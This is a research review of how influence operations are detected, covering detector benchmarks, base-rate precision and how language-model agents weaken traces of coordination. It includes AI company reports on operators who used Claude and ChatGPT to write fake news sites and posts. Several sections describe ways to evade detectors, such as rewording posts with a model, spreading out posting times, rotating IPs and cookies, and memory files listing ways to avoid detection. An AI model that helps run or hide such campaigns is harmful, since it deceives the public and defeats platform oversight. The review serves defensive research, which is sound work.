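A platform needs to catch the next operation, and a detector may have learned habits that only the last one had. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, tested several published detectors on 20 operations from Twitter's archive, using 12 for training and holding back eight. These are macro-F1 scores from balanced tests, in which guessing would give about 0.50:

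| What the detector uses | Familiar campaigns | Later campaign by a familiar actor | Unfamiliar actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account's behaviour (random forest) | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| One account's text (BERT, a language model) | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Similarities between accounts (fused network) | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Similarities between accounts, plus text (IOHunter) | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

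On familiar campaigns, the text-based detector was almost as good as Luceri and colleagues' fused network. It was well behind on later campaigns by familiar actors and did little better than guessing on unfamiliar actors, while the network kept much more of its accuracy. This supports comparing accounts with one another, but not behavioural signals in general, because the detector that used each account's behaviour in isolation did worst. Adding text to the network also helped, so the two kinds of evidence can work together.

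Some operations look different from those in the archive. One detector that Tian and Rizoiu trained on the 12 campaigns found only 42% of the accounts linked to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, even with a false positive rate of 10%. Only 14% of those accounts' tweets were retweets, and they posted mostly through Twitter's website rather than scheduling tools.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026) also tried moving detectors between platforms. In *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations*, they trained detectors on the Internet Research Agency's Twitter accounts and applied them to 96 of its Reddit accounts. A detector that used only the times and types of actions reached an AUC of 0.94, where guessing would give 0.5. The best text detector reached 0.81, although it had scored 0.98 when trained and tested on Reddit.

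Most of the advantage came from looking at when accounts posted. The agency's staff posted during Moscow office hours on both platforms, regardless of the identities they assumed. But other people work regular hours too, and the ordinary users whom the detector wrongly flagged posted mostly on weekdays. A detector trained on Iranian accounts, whose operators kept similar hours, also ranked the Russian accounts fairly well. Posting times can therefore suggest that someone may be posting as a job, but they don't identify the employer.

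Choosing a cutoff was a bigger problem. One version of the detector, which used the hours and weekly schedule of posts, found 74% of the trolls when allowed to wrongly flag 5% of ordinary Reddit users, and 47% when allowed to wrongly flag 1%. The ranking of accounts by suspicion carried over between platforms much better than the cutoff did. A cutoff chosen on Reddit flagged 99% of ordinary Twitter accounts.

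Other detectors don't rely on examples of accounts already labelled as belonging to operations. In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection of Information Operations Users via Behavioral and Language Patterns*, Liu, Halder and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict when accounts would post, and treated accounts as suspicious when their timing was hard to predict. They also used a language model to classify whether each account belonged to an operation, based on its posts and posting times.

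Across five operations, the timing model had an average precision of 0.65, compared with 0.29 for the language model and 0.23 for random scores. (Average precision summarises precision across all levels of recall.) Combining the two models raised the score to 0.72, so the language model added useful information despite performing poorly by itself. Both models were used to identify who belonged to an operation, not whether their claims were true.

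### Where content has done well

Text-based detectors have done fairly well when new material resembles the old. Schneider and colleagues report that *Content-Based Features Predict Social Media Influence Operations* (2020), by Alizadeh, Shapiro and colleagues, used the wording of posts and the websites they linked to, and obtained macro-F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.99 on Chinese, Russian and Venezuelan operations. The score on Russian accounts on Reddit was 0.82. When Tian and Rizoiu rebuilt the method, it matched other text detectors on a single platform, but its AUC was only 0.74 when they moved it from Twitter to Reddit.

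A network can also link accounts by the content of their posts. *Bridging the Narrative Divide* (2025) describes one based on shared narratives. It achieved macro-F1 scores of 0.85 on a Chinese campaign and 0.90 on an Iranian one, outperforming networks built from other traces. This kind of detector has something in common with both sides of the dispute, since it analyzes what posts say but looks for agreement between accounts rather than falsehood.

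*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) examined a botnet that used ChatGPT to promote cryptocurrency scams. Individual bots changed what they posted about more than people did, and this distinguished them from people better than changes in the kinds of action they took. Bots promoting scams may switch subjects more than a political persona would, so the result may not apply to influence operations.

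### Finding a group in a mixed crowd

Scores above 0.90 come from tests on a clean set of trolls and ordinary users. Coordination detectors often have the harder task of picking an operation's accounts out of everyone who discussed the same subject.

In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) compared 20 versions of coordination detectors on 26 labelled operations. Their own method, which keeps four kinds of action in separate layers and accounts for timing, ranked first on a measure of precision. Even so, the highest median F1 among the 20 was 0.39. That figure is generous, because they scored each detector only on the group that best matched the operation.

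Their newer method reached a median of 0.62 when it compared when accounts reposted the same post, although the researchers gave it an advantage by specifying how many accounts to look for. When they combined all seven kinds of action, the typical group it returned was mostly ordinary people, and only 4% to 22% of its members belonged to the operation, depending on what the researchers assumed about chance. Nearly every dataset contained a group more tightly connected than chance would explain, whether or not that group was the operation, so a dense cluster is weak evidence of an operation unless something else supports it.

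An operation can also be too small to stand out. The researchers give each pair of accounts a score of −ln *p* − 1, where *p* is the probability that independent accounts would act so close together. The average score is 0 for independent pairs and *μ* for pairs within the operation. For a fairly small operation, the practical tests they analyse can detect that a group is present when

$$\mu > \frac{\sqrt{n}}{k-1}$$

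where *n* is the number of accounts in the data and *k* is the number in the operation. Among 10,000 accounts, an operation with 101 members needs an average score above 1. One with 51 members needs a score above 2, so halving the operation roughly doubles how closely its accounts must act together before anyone can notice them. The formula assumes that all members coordinate equally, which real operations don't. But it was a fair guide to failure, since the median F1 was at most 0.04 where the theory predicted that detection would be hard or impossible.

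In theory, combining four equally strong and independent signals would halve the required score. In the 26 operations, the gain was smaller because each signal involved a different subset of the accounts. Combining all the signals can dilute a strong one with several weak ones.

### When almost everyone is innocent

Balanced tests also hide how rare operations are. On a platform where a share *q* of accounts belongs to operations, a detector with recall *R* and false positive rate *f* has a precision of

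$$P = \frac{Rq}{Rq + f(1-q)}$$

If 1,000 of a platform's 1,000,000 accounts belong to an operation, a detector with 90% recall finds 900 of them. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9,990 of the other 999,000 accounts, so only about 8% of its flags are correct. Lowering the false positive rate to 0.05% with the same recall cuts the wrong flags to about 500 and raises the share of correct flags to 64%.

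The same calculation can use the error rates from the Reddit tests:

| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Innocent accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical detector | 90% | 1% | 9,990 | 8% |
| Hypothetical detector, stricter | 90% | 0.05% | 500 | 64% |
| Behaviour (GAIL), after ten actions | 89% | 8.5% | 85,000 | 1% |
| Text embeddings, after ten actions | 82% | 17% | 172,000 | 0.5% |
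| Posting schedule, trained on Twitter | 47% | 1% | 9,990 | 4.5% |

In the balanced test, the behavioural classifier had a precision of 91%. Where campaign accounts are much rarer, it would still outperform the text classifier by about two to one, but 99 of every 100 people it flagged would be innocent. Neither classifier's results would be enough on their own to decide whom to remove.

Narrowing the pool of accounts first makes detectors much more precise. If half of the accounts in a suspicious cluster belong to an operation, about 99% of the accounts flagged by a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate will be part of it. Such clusters are hard to find because many dense clusters consist mainly of ordinary people.

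Very low false positive rates may be achievable, at least for spam. Liu, Tan and Liu (2026), in *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, describe a Google system that looks for networks of related accounts posting AI-generated spam on video platforms. One part finds accounts that seem connected, another recognises patterns in synthetic content, and language models help interpret new kinds of spam. They report a false positive rate below 0.05% on 16,250 channels. The system routes 74% of cases automatically and saves more than 1,100 hours of review a week.

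A false positive rate of 0.05% among 16,250 channels means at most about eight mistakes, so the estimate depends on very few cases. The channels were also already candidates for review, and the rate could differ among all the accounts on a platform. Nor does the false positive rate measure how many spam networks the system missed.

Spam is probably easier to detect than political influence operations. A spammer usually needs a lot of videos and a way to make money from them, and both tend to leave repeated traces. An influence operation can succeed with a few persuasive accounts that never sell anything. Political volunteers also share slogans, links and schedules for legitimate reasons, so they resemble an influence operation much more than an ordinary video channel resembles a spam network.

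### Labels that come from takedowns

Nearly all these tests use a platform's list of removed accounts as the truth. If the platform found those accounts through suspicious timing, a detector that looks for suspicious timing will score well even if it misses accounts that hid their timing, because the platform may never have listed them.

Suppose an operation has 1,000 accounts. The platform catches 600 that post in sync and misses 400 that don't. Researchers then test two detectors on the 600:

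| | Timing detector | Text detector |
|---|---|---|
| Finds among the 600 exposed accounts | 570 | 360 |
| Would find among the 400 hidden accounts | 40 | 240 |
| Recall in the test | 95% | 60% |
| Recall on the whole operation | 61% | 60% |

The timing detector scores far higher than the text detector in the test, though the two perform about equally well. The result is even more misleading if some of the hidden accounts are mislabeled as ordinary users, because each one the text detector correctly flags counts as a false positive.

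Iannucci and colleagues tried four ways of simulating chance. The crudest ones recovered the known operations best, even though they ignored people's daily rhythms and the way news makes many people post at once. The labelled accounts evidently weren't hiding among these ordinary patterns. The researchers suggest that platforms may have missed the accounts that hid better.

A second explanation they suggest is that the datasets contain at most 100 posts from each ordinary account on the dates they cover, but much longer histories from the operations. In the data that Liu and colleagues used, operation accounts averaged about 410 posts each and ordinary accounts about 65, even after the researchers limited the operations' daily posts. Part of the apparent behavioural difference may come from the data collection.

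Takedown labels don't always favour detectors that look at behaviour. A platform can identify an account from its internet address or device, neither of which shows how the account posts in public. Schneider and colleagues think this may explain the three trolls their classifiers kept missing, though they add that Reddit may have been wrong about them. Labels from outside the platforms would be a better test. When an AI company traces an operation through what its operators asked a chatbot to do, it can list the accounts involved whether or not they posted in sync.

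## How language agents weaken the traces of coordination

Researchers who create a campaign and plant it among real posts know exactly who belongs to it, so they don't need takedown lists. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) did this with campaigns written by a language model. They started from 1.07 million messages that 195 public Telegram channels posted between March and August 2025. About a fifth of the messages concerned the conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Israel and Iran. A Telegram channel broadcasts to subscribers, so the detectors compared channels instead of personal accounts.

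Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 invented channels. Every channel imitated the writing style of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day about the news as cover. Usually four times a day, it also pushed a made-up story, such as a rumour that a new humanitarian corridor would open. The researchers created 20 kinds of campaign, varying the wording, timing, links, size and number of posts, and generated each kind three times. They posted none of this on Telegram, and ran five detectors on the mixture of real and invented channels.

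The table gives each detector's AUC, here its chance of ranking a campaign channel above a real one (0.5 for guessing).

| What the detector compares | Campaigns that leave this trace | AUC | Other campaigns | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Every channel posts the same text | 1.00 | Reworded | 0.36–0.53 |
| Shared links | Story posts carry the same link | 1.00 | No link | 0.48–0.51 |
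| Timing | Posts within five minutes of each other | 0.95–0.97 | Spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar wording | Every channel posts the same text | 1.00 | Reworded | 0.63–0.98 |
| Similar meaning | Four story posts a day | 1.00 | One story post a day | 0.87–0.94 |

### Identical text, links and timing

Repeating the same text saves an operator effort but does little for the campaign's purpose, so the operator can remove this trace by having a language model reword the posts, with almost no loss to the campaign. In most of the reworded campaigns, the identical-text detector did slightly worse than guessing, because real news channels sometimes post the same text as one another and so looked more coordinated than the campaign.

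Investigators have found this kind of rewording on X. Alethea's *How Generative AI Is Being Used and Confused by Inauthentic Influence Campaigns* describes at least 400 accounts that promoted messages aligned with the second Trump administration. They posted many slight variations on the same text, which the firm calls "PromptPasta", after "copypasta", or repeatedly copied and pasted text. Although Alethea found this network, it says such posts are harder to detect than identical ones. The firm sells detection services and gives no detection rates to support the claim.

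Some agents don't vary their posts at all. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) studied 27,270 AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for such agents, and found at least one sign of coordination in 13.7% of them. In the largest case, 136 agent names posted an identical command to create a cryptocurrency token a total of 2,411 times, though these agents may have had no reason to hide their coordination.

Links are harder to give up when a campaign exists to send people somewhere. Accounts promoting an ad-funded website, for example, have to direct visitors to it somehow. The bridge campaign links to the local paper to look credible, but its 200 accounts could complain about road traffic without any links.

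Exact timing is also mostly a convenience for the people running a campaign. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* cites research showing that coordinated accounts already adjust their posting intervals. The timing detector in the Telegram study looked for channels that repeatedly posted in the same two-minute intervals, so it was bound to perform poorly when a campaign spread its posts over six hours. A wider interval might find more of the campaign, but it would also pick up ordinary news-sharing. In the real data, half of all forwarded messages moved from one channel to the next within about two hours, and a tenth did so within about two minutes.

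The accounts in the bridge campaign can't avoid posting around the same time, because they have to make their case before the council votes. Real residents will also be posting more then.

### Shared wording and meaning

Similar wording was harder to remove than identical wording. After the model rewrote the posts in ten-channel campaigns about an invented organisation, the wording detector still had an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93, partly because the posts kept repeating the organisation's name. Its AUC was 0.74 for a paraphrased rumour with no distinctive name and 0.63 for a paraphrased campaign with only five channels.

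The detector that compared posts by meaning used embeddings that place an English post close to its Russian translation. It ranked the channels almost perfectly in every campaign with four story posts a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. When an analyst selected as many top-ranked channels as the campaign contained, at least 87% of the selected channels belonged to the campaign.

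This success depended on how much the campaign posted. With one story post a day and no distinctive names, the AUC was still 0.94 for paraphrased posts and 0.87 when each channel restated the rumour in its own voice. But with 195 real channels, an AUC of 0.94 means that about 12 of them rank above a typical campaign channel. Among the ten most suspicious channels, on average one in ten belonged to the campaign when it paraphrased posts, and about one in 30 when it used separate voices.

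The scoring formula explains the drop. For channels *i* and *j*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis count the pairs of matching posts, *c*<sub>ij</sub>, and adjust for the number of original posts each channel published, *n*<sub>i</sub> and *n*<sub>j</sub>:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij}}{\sqrt{n_i n_j}}$$

A channel's suspicion score is the sum of its five highest values of *w*. If each story post matches exactly one post from every other campaign channel and the cover posts match nothing, a channel with four story posts among 14 posts a day has *w* = 4/14 and a score of 1.43. With one story post among 11, the score falls to 0.45. In one week of real data without any campaign, a tenth of the channels scored above 0.44, so the quiet campaign looks much like the most repetitive real channels.

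A campaign's purpose constrains the meaning of its messages more than their wording. The nurse can complain about ambulances and the bus driver about timetables, but both eventually have to favour the bridge. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) argues that individual messages from coordinated agents can look organic while their influence appears only in the overall balance of opinion. In its simulation, adding 80 opposing agents raised the share of posts against abortion by 12.5% and the share against capitalism by 33.2%. A detector can look for such a shift, but people genuinely changing their minds would produce a similar one.

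### Which channels were wrongly flagged

Antonakaki and Ioannidis measured how many real channels each detector would wrongly flag when set to catch 80% of a campaign's channels. For campaigns with four story posts a day, the meaning detector flagged at most 0.3% of the real channels. For the quiet campaign with separate voices, it flagged 16.6%, or about 32 real channels for every eight from the campaign, so four out of five flags would be wrong.

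The rate of these errors varied by type of channel. The detector flagged 30% of the "alternative geopolitics" channels, 29% of those that compile public intelligence about the conflict, and 27% of those aligned with Iran. It flagged 16% of pro-Russian channels, 2% of Palestinian and Arab ones, and no Israeli ones.

The detector for similar wording made different mistakes. During the first two weeks of the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, it flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%), 56% of the intelligence channels and 8% of the Palestinian and Arab ones. The Israeli sample is small, and the researchers assigned the political labels themselves.

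Since the Israeli channels did best under one detector and worst under the other, the errors don't seem to come from a simple bias against one side. Antonakaki and Ioannidis think the channels most at risk are those that publish similar material, such as aggregators relaying the same news agencies and state-aligned outlets repeating one another. But a platform that used such a detector against quiet campaigns would still flag some political communities much more than others.

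### Why detection failed inside the simulation

The researchers also built a simulation of the Telegram network, which they call a digital twin. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, played 100 of the real channels, using each channel's past posts as a guide. Real messages from 20 state-affiliated channels supplied the news. The simulation followed the real daily rise and fall of posts about the conflict quite well, with a correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.64 for the better of two simple statistical models. However, it underestimated the shock of the war. Simulated posts about the conflict roughly doubled on the first day, while real posts rose more than tenfold.

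When Antonakaki and Ioannidis planted campaigns in the simulation, every detector failed. The detector for meaning had an AUC of 0.57 to 0.61, even though each campaign channel published four story posts a day. To catch 80% of the campaign, it also had to flag 62 to 72 of the 120 other channels.

The main reason they give is that the simulated channels were too alike. The channels all reacted to the same news, and the same model wrote their posts. With no campaign present, the median suspicion score was 6.1 in the simulation, about 40 times the 0.14 in the real data. Almost any campaign would be hard to detect against a baseline that high.

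The campaign channels also published far more cover posts in the simulation, about 45 a day instead of ten. Under the same assumptions, this would lower a campaign channel's score from 1.43 to about 0.40, below the quiet campaign's score. The extra cover posts might therefore have seriously hampered detection even against a real background. Antonakaki and Ioannidis acknowledge that the experiment changed both the volume of cover posts and the background at once.

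When the campaigns succeeded, they became harder to separate from their audience. When ordinary simulated channels could see the campaign's posts, 10 to 15 of them restated the story in their own words. In each run of the paraphrased campaign, the ordinary channels that the detector wrongly flagged included 11 that had done this. A detector could likewise mistake a real resident who repeats the fictional nurse's argument for another of the agency's accounts.

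Schroeder and colleagues propose testing detectors in simulated networks, but a detector could fail there because the simulated public is too uniform, or do well because the simulated campaign is too crude. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also warn that posts on real platforms may become more uniform as more people use language models to write them.

The model's writing is still recognisable. A simple classifier based on short sequences of characters distinguished simulated posts from real ones with an AUC of 0.96. Such a classifier could help find a campaign, but it would also flag honest people who use the same model. The planted campaigns were also simpler than real ones might be, because all of them used new channels and none reacted to being detected.

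### Agents that nobody asked to hide

Agents can also leave traces of coordination simply because they share a goal. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Ye and colleagues, 2026) simulated a social network of 50 agents, ten of which ran an influence operation to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 were modelled on real Twitter users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed. The researchers ran the 50-step simulation ten times for each of three levels of awareness.

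At the first level, the operation's agents shared a goal but didn't know who their teammates were. At the second, they had a list of teammates. At the third, they also reviewed their results every five steps and suggested strategies, which a separate agent combined into a plan.

| Measure | Ordinary agents | Shared goal | Known teammates | Joint planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density (share of possible links among the agents that exist) | 0.45–0.47 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
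| Similarity of posts | 0.61–0.64 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Similarity in which posts they reshared | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Orlando and colleagues conclude that revealing teammates' identities alone can produce almost as much coordination as joint planning. But the instructions that revealed those identities also told the agents to coordinate actively, adding that "coordination is not optional". Some of the increase at the second level may therefore show only that the agents followed instructions.

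The first level is better evidence that traces appear without anyone requesting them. Those agents did not know their teammates, yet they were much more closely connected than ordinary agents, and their reshares were more than twice as similar. However, they were promoting the same candidate and hashtag, which would make their posts more alike, while the ordinary agents' posts would differ more because those agents belonged to two opposing camps.

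The pattern also appeared in a single larger simulation with 100 operation agents among 500. The similarity of reshares rose from 0.28 with only a shared goal to 0.40 with joint planning, while the similarity of posts stayed about the same. Density was below 0.05 at all three levels, partly because each agent had only a 4% chance of acting at each step. A detector that relies on dense connections could miss a large group whose members are rarely active.

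USC Information Sciences Institute's *USC study finds AI agents can autonomously coordinate propaganda campaigns* emphasises that every post was slightly different and that the resulting conversations would seem genuine. They may seem so to someone reading a few posts, but the same study found that the agents' posts and reshares were unusually similar, and detectors measure similarity in much the same way. The researchers didn't run a detector, so they can't say how many of the agents it would have found.

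Nobody asked the agents to hide, and the simulated platform never suspended anyone. The experiment therefore shows what coordination may look like by default, but not what traces would remain if the agents tried to avoid detection.

### The shape of the network

Language agents can also choose whom to follow and whose posts to like, which affects detectors that examine the network around an account. These are often bot detectors, which check whether one account is automated, not whether several are acting together. An operation run by human staff could have no bots, and an openly automated weather account isn't part of an operation. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) makes a similar distinction between classifying accounts and discovering campaigns.

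*Beyond Individual Mimicry* (Bu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested bot detectors on a simulated botnet called GraphMind. In the earlier simulated botnets it examined, most bots were isolated from one another, which made them easy to recognise. GraphMind's bots formed a more human-like network, with an average of 4.8 steps between two accounts, compared with 4.7 on Facebook.

Three detectors that use several kinds of connection between accounts had F1 scores of 76% to 87% on three earlier simulated botnets, but only 60% to 68% on GraphMind. When the researchers removed the two components that made GraphMind's connections more realistic, the scores rose above 80%. This is good evidence that the shape of the network caused the drop.

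The detectors still did better than guessing, classifying 69% to 74% of accounts correctly in a test with equal numbers of people and bots. They weren't especially strong to begin with, since their F1 scores were only 45% to 58% on TwiBot-22, the collection of real Twitter accounts they were trained on. The other simulated botnets are a fairer comparison for GraphMind than the older collections Bu and colleagues use, on which detectors scored 85% to 95%.

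GraphMind's bots were built to connect with one another, which made each look more human but also joined them into a group. Bu and colleagues didn't test whether a coordination detector could find that group, so their results don't show that one would fail.

Some connections between accounts are also part of a campaign's purpose. The agency in the bridge campaign can vary which of its rented accounts like and share the others' posts, and when, but if the accounts stop doing so, the agency loses the popularity it paid for. An agent can follow any number of residents, but it can't make them follow it back.

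### Fewer posts from real operations

Operators may already be posting less to look more human. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* examined thousands of pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and found their number of posts had fallen by half. The accounts posted more slowly, and more of the pro-Russian ones were inactive for a long stretch each day, as a person would be when asleep. The median number of languages that pro-Russian accounts used rose from two to six. The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled for pro-Russian accounts and doubled for pro-Chinese ones.

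Two Six Technologies believes operators are probably using AI to improve their posts and reach new audiences, and that they are also trying to avoid bot detectors. It inferred this from the accounts' behaviour, which could have other explanations, such as smaller budgets. The company also sells detection, so it benefits if clients think their opponents are becoming harder to find.

Its method leaves out "deep cover" accounts, which discuss another country's politics without mentioning Russia, China or Ukraine, and disposable accounts that promote a single story. It would exclude the fictional nurse in the bridge campaign and might exclude many of the quietest real accounts.

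The accounts it did find still partly depended on one another. In 2026, only 10% of posts from the whole group contained original content, compared with 72% of posts from a small set of pro-Russian accounts with tens of thousands of followers. Those accounts produced much of the material that the others spread. This suggests that a detector looking for shared sources would still find plenty of evidence.

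### Staying quiet or being seen

An operation that posts less is harder to detect, but it also has fewer chances to influence anyone. In the Telegram experiment, reducing the campaign from four story posts a day to one made the best detector far less useful. Real readers never saw the posts, so nobody knows how much influence the campaign would have lost by posting less.

An operator could make up for each account posting less often by using more accounts. If each of the bridge campaign's 200 accounts cut its posts from four a day to one, the agency would need 800 accounts to publish as much as before. But larger groups can be easier to find. In the Telegram study, the wording detector's AUC for paraphrased campaigns rose from 0.63 with 5 channels to 0.88 with 10 and 0.95 with 20.

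Simulations give conflicting results on whether closer coordination increases reach. In Orlando and colleagues' experiment, ordinary agents reshared each of the operation's posts an average of 0.75 times when the operation's agents had only a shared goal, and 1.19 times when the operation's agents planned together. Planning together also made their own reshares more similar, which left stronger traces of coordination.

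*When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation with 100 malicious agents among 1,000. Agents that took orders from a leader behaved more alike and spread less misinformation than agents that coordinated among themselves. With the total number of initial posts held constant, many agents with low activity also attracted more engagement than one very active agent.

Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 repeatedly look for malicious agents and ban those it found. Its accuracy fell slightly, from 94.7% to 91.3%, as the remaining malicious agents began to imitate harmless discussion. But accuracy is a poor measure here because 900 of the 1,000 agents were harmless, so a detector that flagged nobody would have started with an accuracy of 90%.

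Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement-Learning Based Covert Social Influence Operations*, came closest to measuring, with real people, the trade-off between influence and the risk of discovery. They ran four simulated operations for five days on an experimental social network. The software controlling the accounts learned by trial and error, gaining rewards for influence and losing them when a detector suspended an account. Kumar and colleagues report that it balanced influence against that risk, though in "nuanced and unexpected" ways.

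*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same experiment in more detail. The experiment involved 80 bots and 225 recruited participants, only 86 of whom took an active part. Men and women were about equally good at spotting the bots, with F1 scores of around 0.45. Combining participants' reports with automated detectors worked better than either alone.

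The platform's detector in that experiment judged accounts one at a time, using features such as how often they posted and how quickly they gained followers. The software therefore learned to keep individual accounts from looking like bots, but it was never penalised for making them look alike. No one has yet measured how much influence an operation would have to give up to escape a coordination detector.

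## What still exposes an AI-run campaign

Supporters of coordination detection reply that somebody still has to run the accounts, however much the posts vary. In the bridge campaign, one agency pays for the servers, a few employees log in from the same office, and the 2,200 accounts need phone numbers. Rewording the nurse's complaint doesn't change any of this. This argument holds for some AI-run campaigns, but much of the evidence is visible only to the companies whose services the operators use.

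### The LKM Company network

A case Anthropic published in September 2026 is a good test of the reply. LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, used Claude to fill about 70 websites that posed as independent local newsrooms. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake X accounts commented on the articles and promoted them. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The main targets were the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC).

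Claude wrote some of the articles from scratch and rewrote others from real journalists' work. It might slant one story in opposite political directions for different audiences, or add politics to a story that had none. The agency also moved stories to unrelated countries without their original context. Its requests always specified the same output format, an exact length, and three or four links to other pages on the site, to help it rank higher in search results. The articles carried the bylines of invented journalists.

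A detector that compares wording or meaning could easily miss the link between a left-leaning article in Portuguese and a right-leaning one in English. But the network also left traces in its timing and infrastructure. Its operators registered the web addresses from France within ten weeks in mid-2025, and created most of the fake accounts that June and July. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the DRC and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, changing the tone for each region, and many X accounts spread the links. All the sites ran behind what was in effect a single installation of the web software, which allowed Anthropic to trace them to one operator.

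Anthropic could not confirm who the network's customers were. The network switched political sides, apparently to suit whoever was paying. Anthropic suspects that at least one customer had a stake in the conflict between the DRC and Rwanda, because the articles about the DRC usually supported the Congolese government. There were 318 of these articles, less than 4% of the total, so they are weak evidence about who paid for the rest. Anthropic found no evidence that any government directed the work.

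The agency could have hidden some of these traces fairly easily by publishing the articles over a whole day and dividing the sites among several hosting accounts. Shared infrastructure can also have an innocent explanation. A newspaper chain may run dozens of local sites on one system and publish the same agency report on all of them at once. LKM's network was deceptive because its journalists were fake and its owner was hidden.

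### Public and private evidence

Anthropic could compare the public traces with the agency's own requests to Claude. The table shows who could normally see each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | Outside researcher | X | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar articles three minutes apart | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Account creation dates and AI-generated profile photos | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shared deployment behind the websites | Possibly, with technical skill | Possibly | Yes |
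| Phone numbers, devices and login addresses of the X accounts | No | Yes | No |
| Requests to Claude | No | No | Yes |
| Identity of the paying client | No | No | Not confirmed |

An outside researcher might have found the network from the first three rows, but would first have needed a reason to compare these 70 sites out of the millions online. Anthropic found the Claude account while investigating influence operations in the region. It then published a sample of the sites and shared the deployment's identifier so that other companies could look for the rest.

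Operators can also manipulate what appears in a platform's private records. In another of Anthropic's cases, a Turkish technology company sold a system for Malaysian politics that managed about 1,000 fake X accounts. The software made each account behave normally for a while before using it. It also kept changing the accounts' IP addresses (which show where a device connects from) and cookies (small files that let a website recognise a browser). This makes it harder for a platform to notice that one operator controls all the accounts. The company still exposed itself by building the system with Claude.

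### What an AI company sees before publication

Operators often tell a chatbot things they would never tell the public. In Kenya, one user asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 tweets that would look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Many of the tweets praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Anthropic could see that a single request had produced what would look like 50 separate opinions to a reader on X.

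Plans and persona files reveal more about a campaign. An operator whom Anthropic links with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates ran a Claude persona called "Deadshot". Across hundreds of sessions, its standing instructions repeated the mission of dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide. The operator also managed about 300 fake influencer accounts. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) reports that the operators of the campaigns about data centres and tariffs asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several social media platforms.

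Sometimes an AI company can act before the accounts do anything. In June 2026, Anthropic banned a user, apparently working for a commercial surveillance firm, who had created more than 255 synthetic social media identities. Anthropic thinks the user meant to deploy them later and does not believe anyone had used them yet.

The hardest case for the supporters' reply involved people working for the media outlets of an exiled Iranian opposition group. Their Claude accounts shared no infrastructure and showed no visible signs of coordination, but they used the same AI agent platform, with memory files that listed banned words, approved sources and ways to avoid detection. Anthropic points out that with a central setup like this, the people producing content need not coordinate with or even know one another. Language agents can therefore replace one trace of coordination with another that may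 be visible only to the company that runs the model.

Anthropic identified seven of the nine influence operations in its September report through its own detection systems and investigations. The other two began with outside tips. INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner, which investigate Russian influence, alerted Anthropic to an operation in the Central African Republic, where a Russian-speaking user was producing material for a local radio station. OpenAI reported a returning offender on its own platform, which led Anthropic to the Kenyan case. The nine are cases Anthropic considered notable, so they can't show how many operations it missed. Outsiders also can't check the conversations behind its conclusions.

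An AI company cannot directly observe what happens to content after it leaves the company's service. Anthropic then has to rely on public evidence and data from other companies, and it could not tell how much real engagement the Iranian opposition network attracted. AI companies also cannot see what operators do with another company's model. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian operation that tried to use other companies' AI tools to make videos for YouTube.

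### Fake journalists and unwitting researchers

Two operations described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published in October 2026, had less need for large groups of fake accounts. One, run from Iran, invented seven journalists, supposedly from Western countries. The operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles, mostly about the US-Iran war, and to write pitches to editors. Almost 100 of the articles appeared in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026.

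Seven writers pitching to different editors leave little for a coordination detector to compare. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports a public clue about at least one of them. "Ervin B. Hoskins" claimed to be an American freelance writer, but Instagram's transparency information placed his account in Iran, and X's showed that he connected through an Android app for West Asia. An editor who checked might have become suspicious, although a careful operator can disguise a location.

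The other operation ran a supposed think tank, the Social Research Center, from Russia. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. Russian operatives appeared to control it through an invented person. They recruited real people in Latin America, who apparently did their research in good faith without knowing whom they worked for. These employees, rather than a language model, seem to have written much of what the centre published.

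This is a serious problem for coordination detectors because the staff were real and their work was original. A truth classifier would also have flagged little of the honest research. It might have done better with the fake leaked documents and audio recordings, since Antoniuk reports that fact-checkers and officials publicly rebutted some of the operation's false claims.

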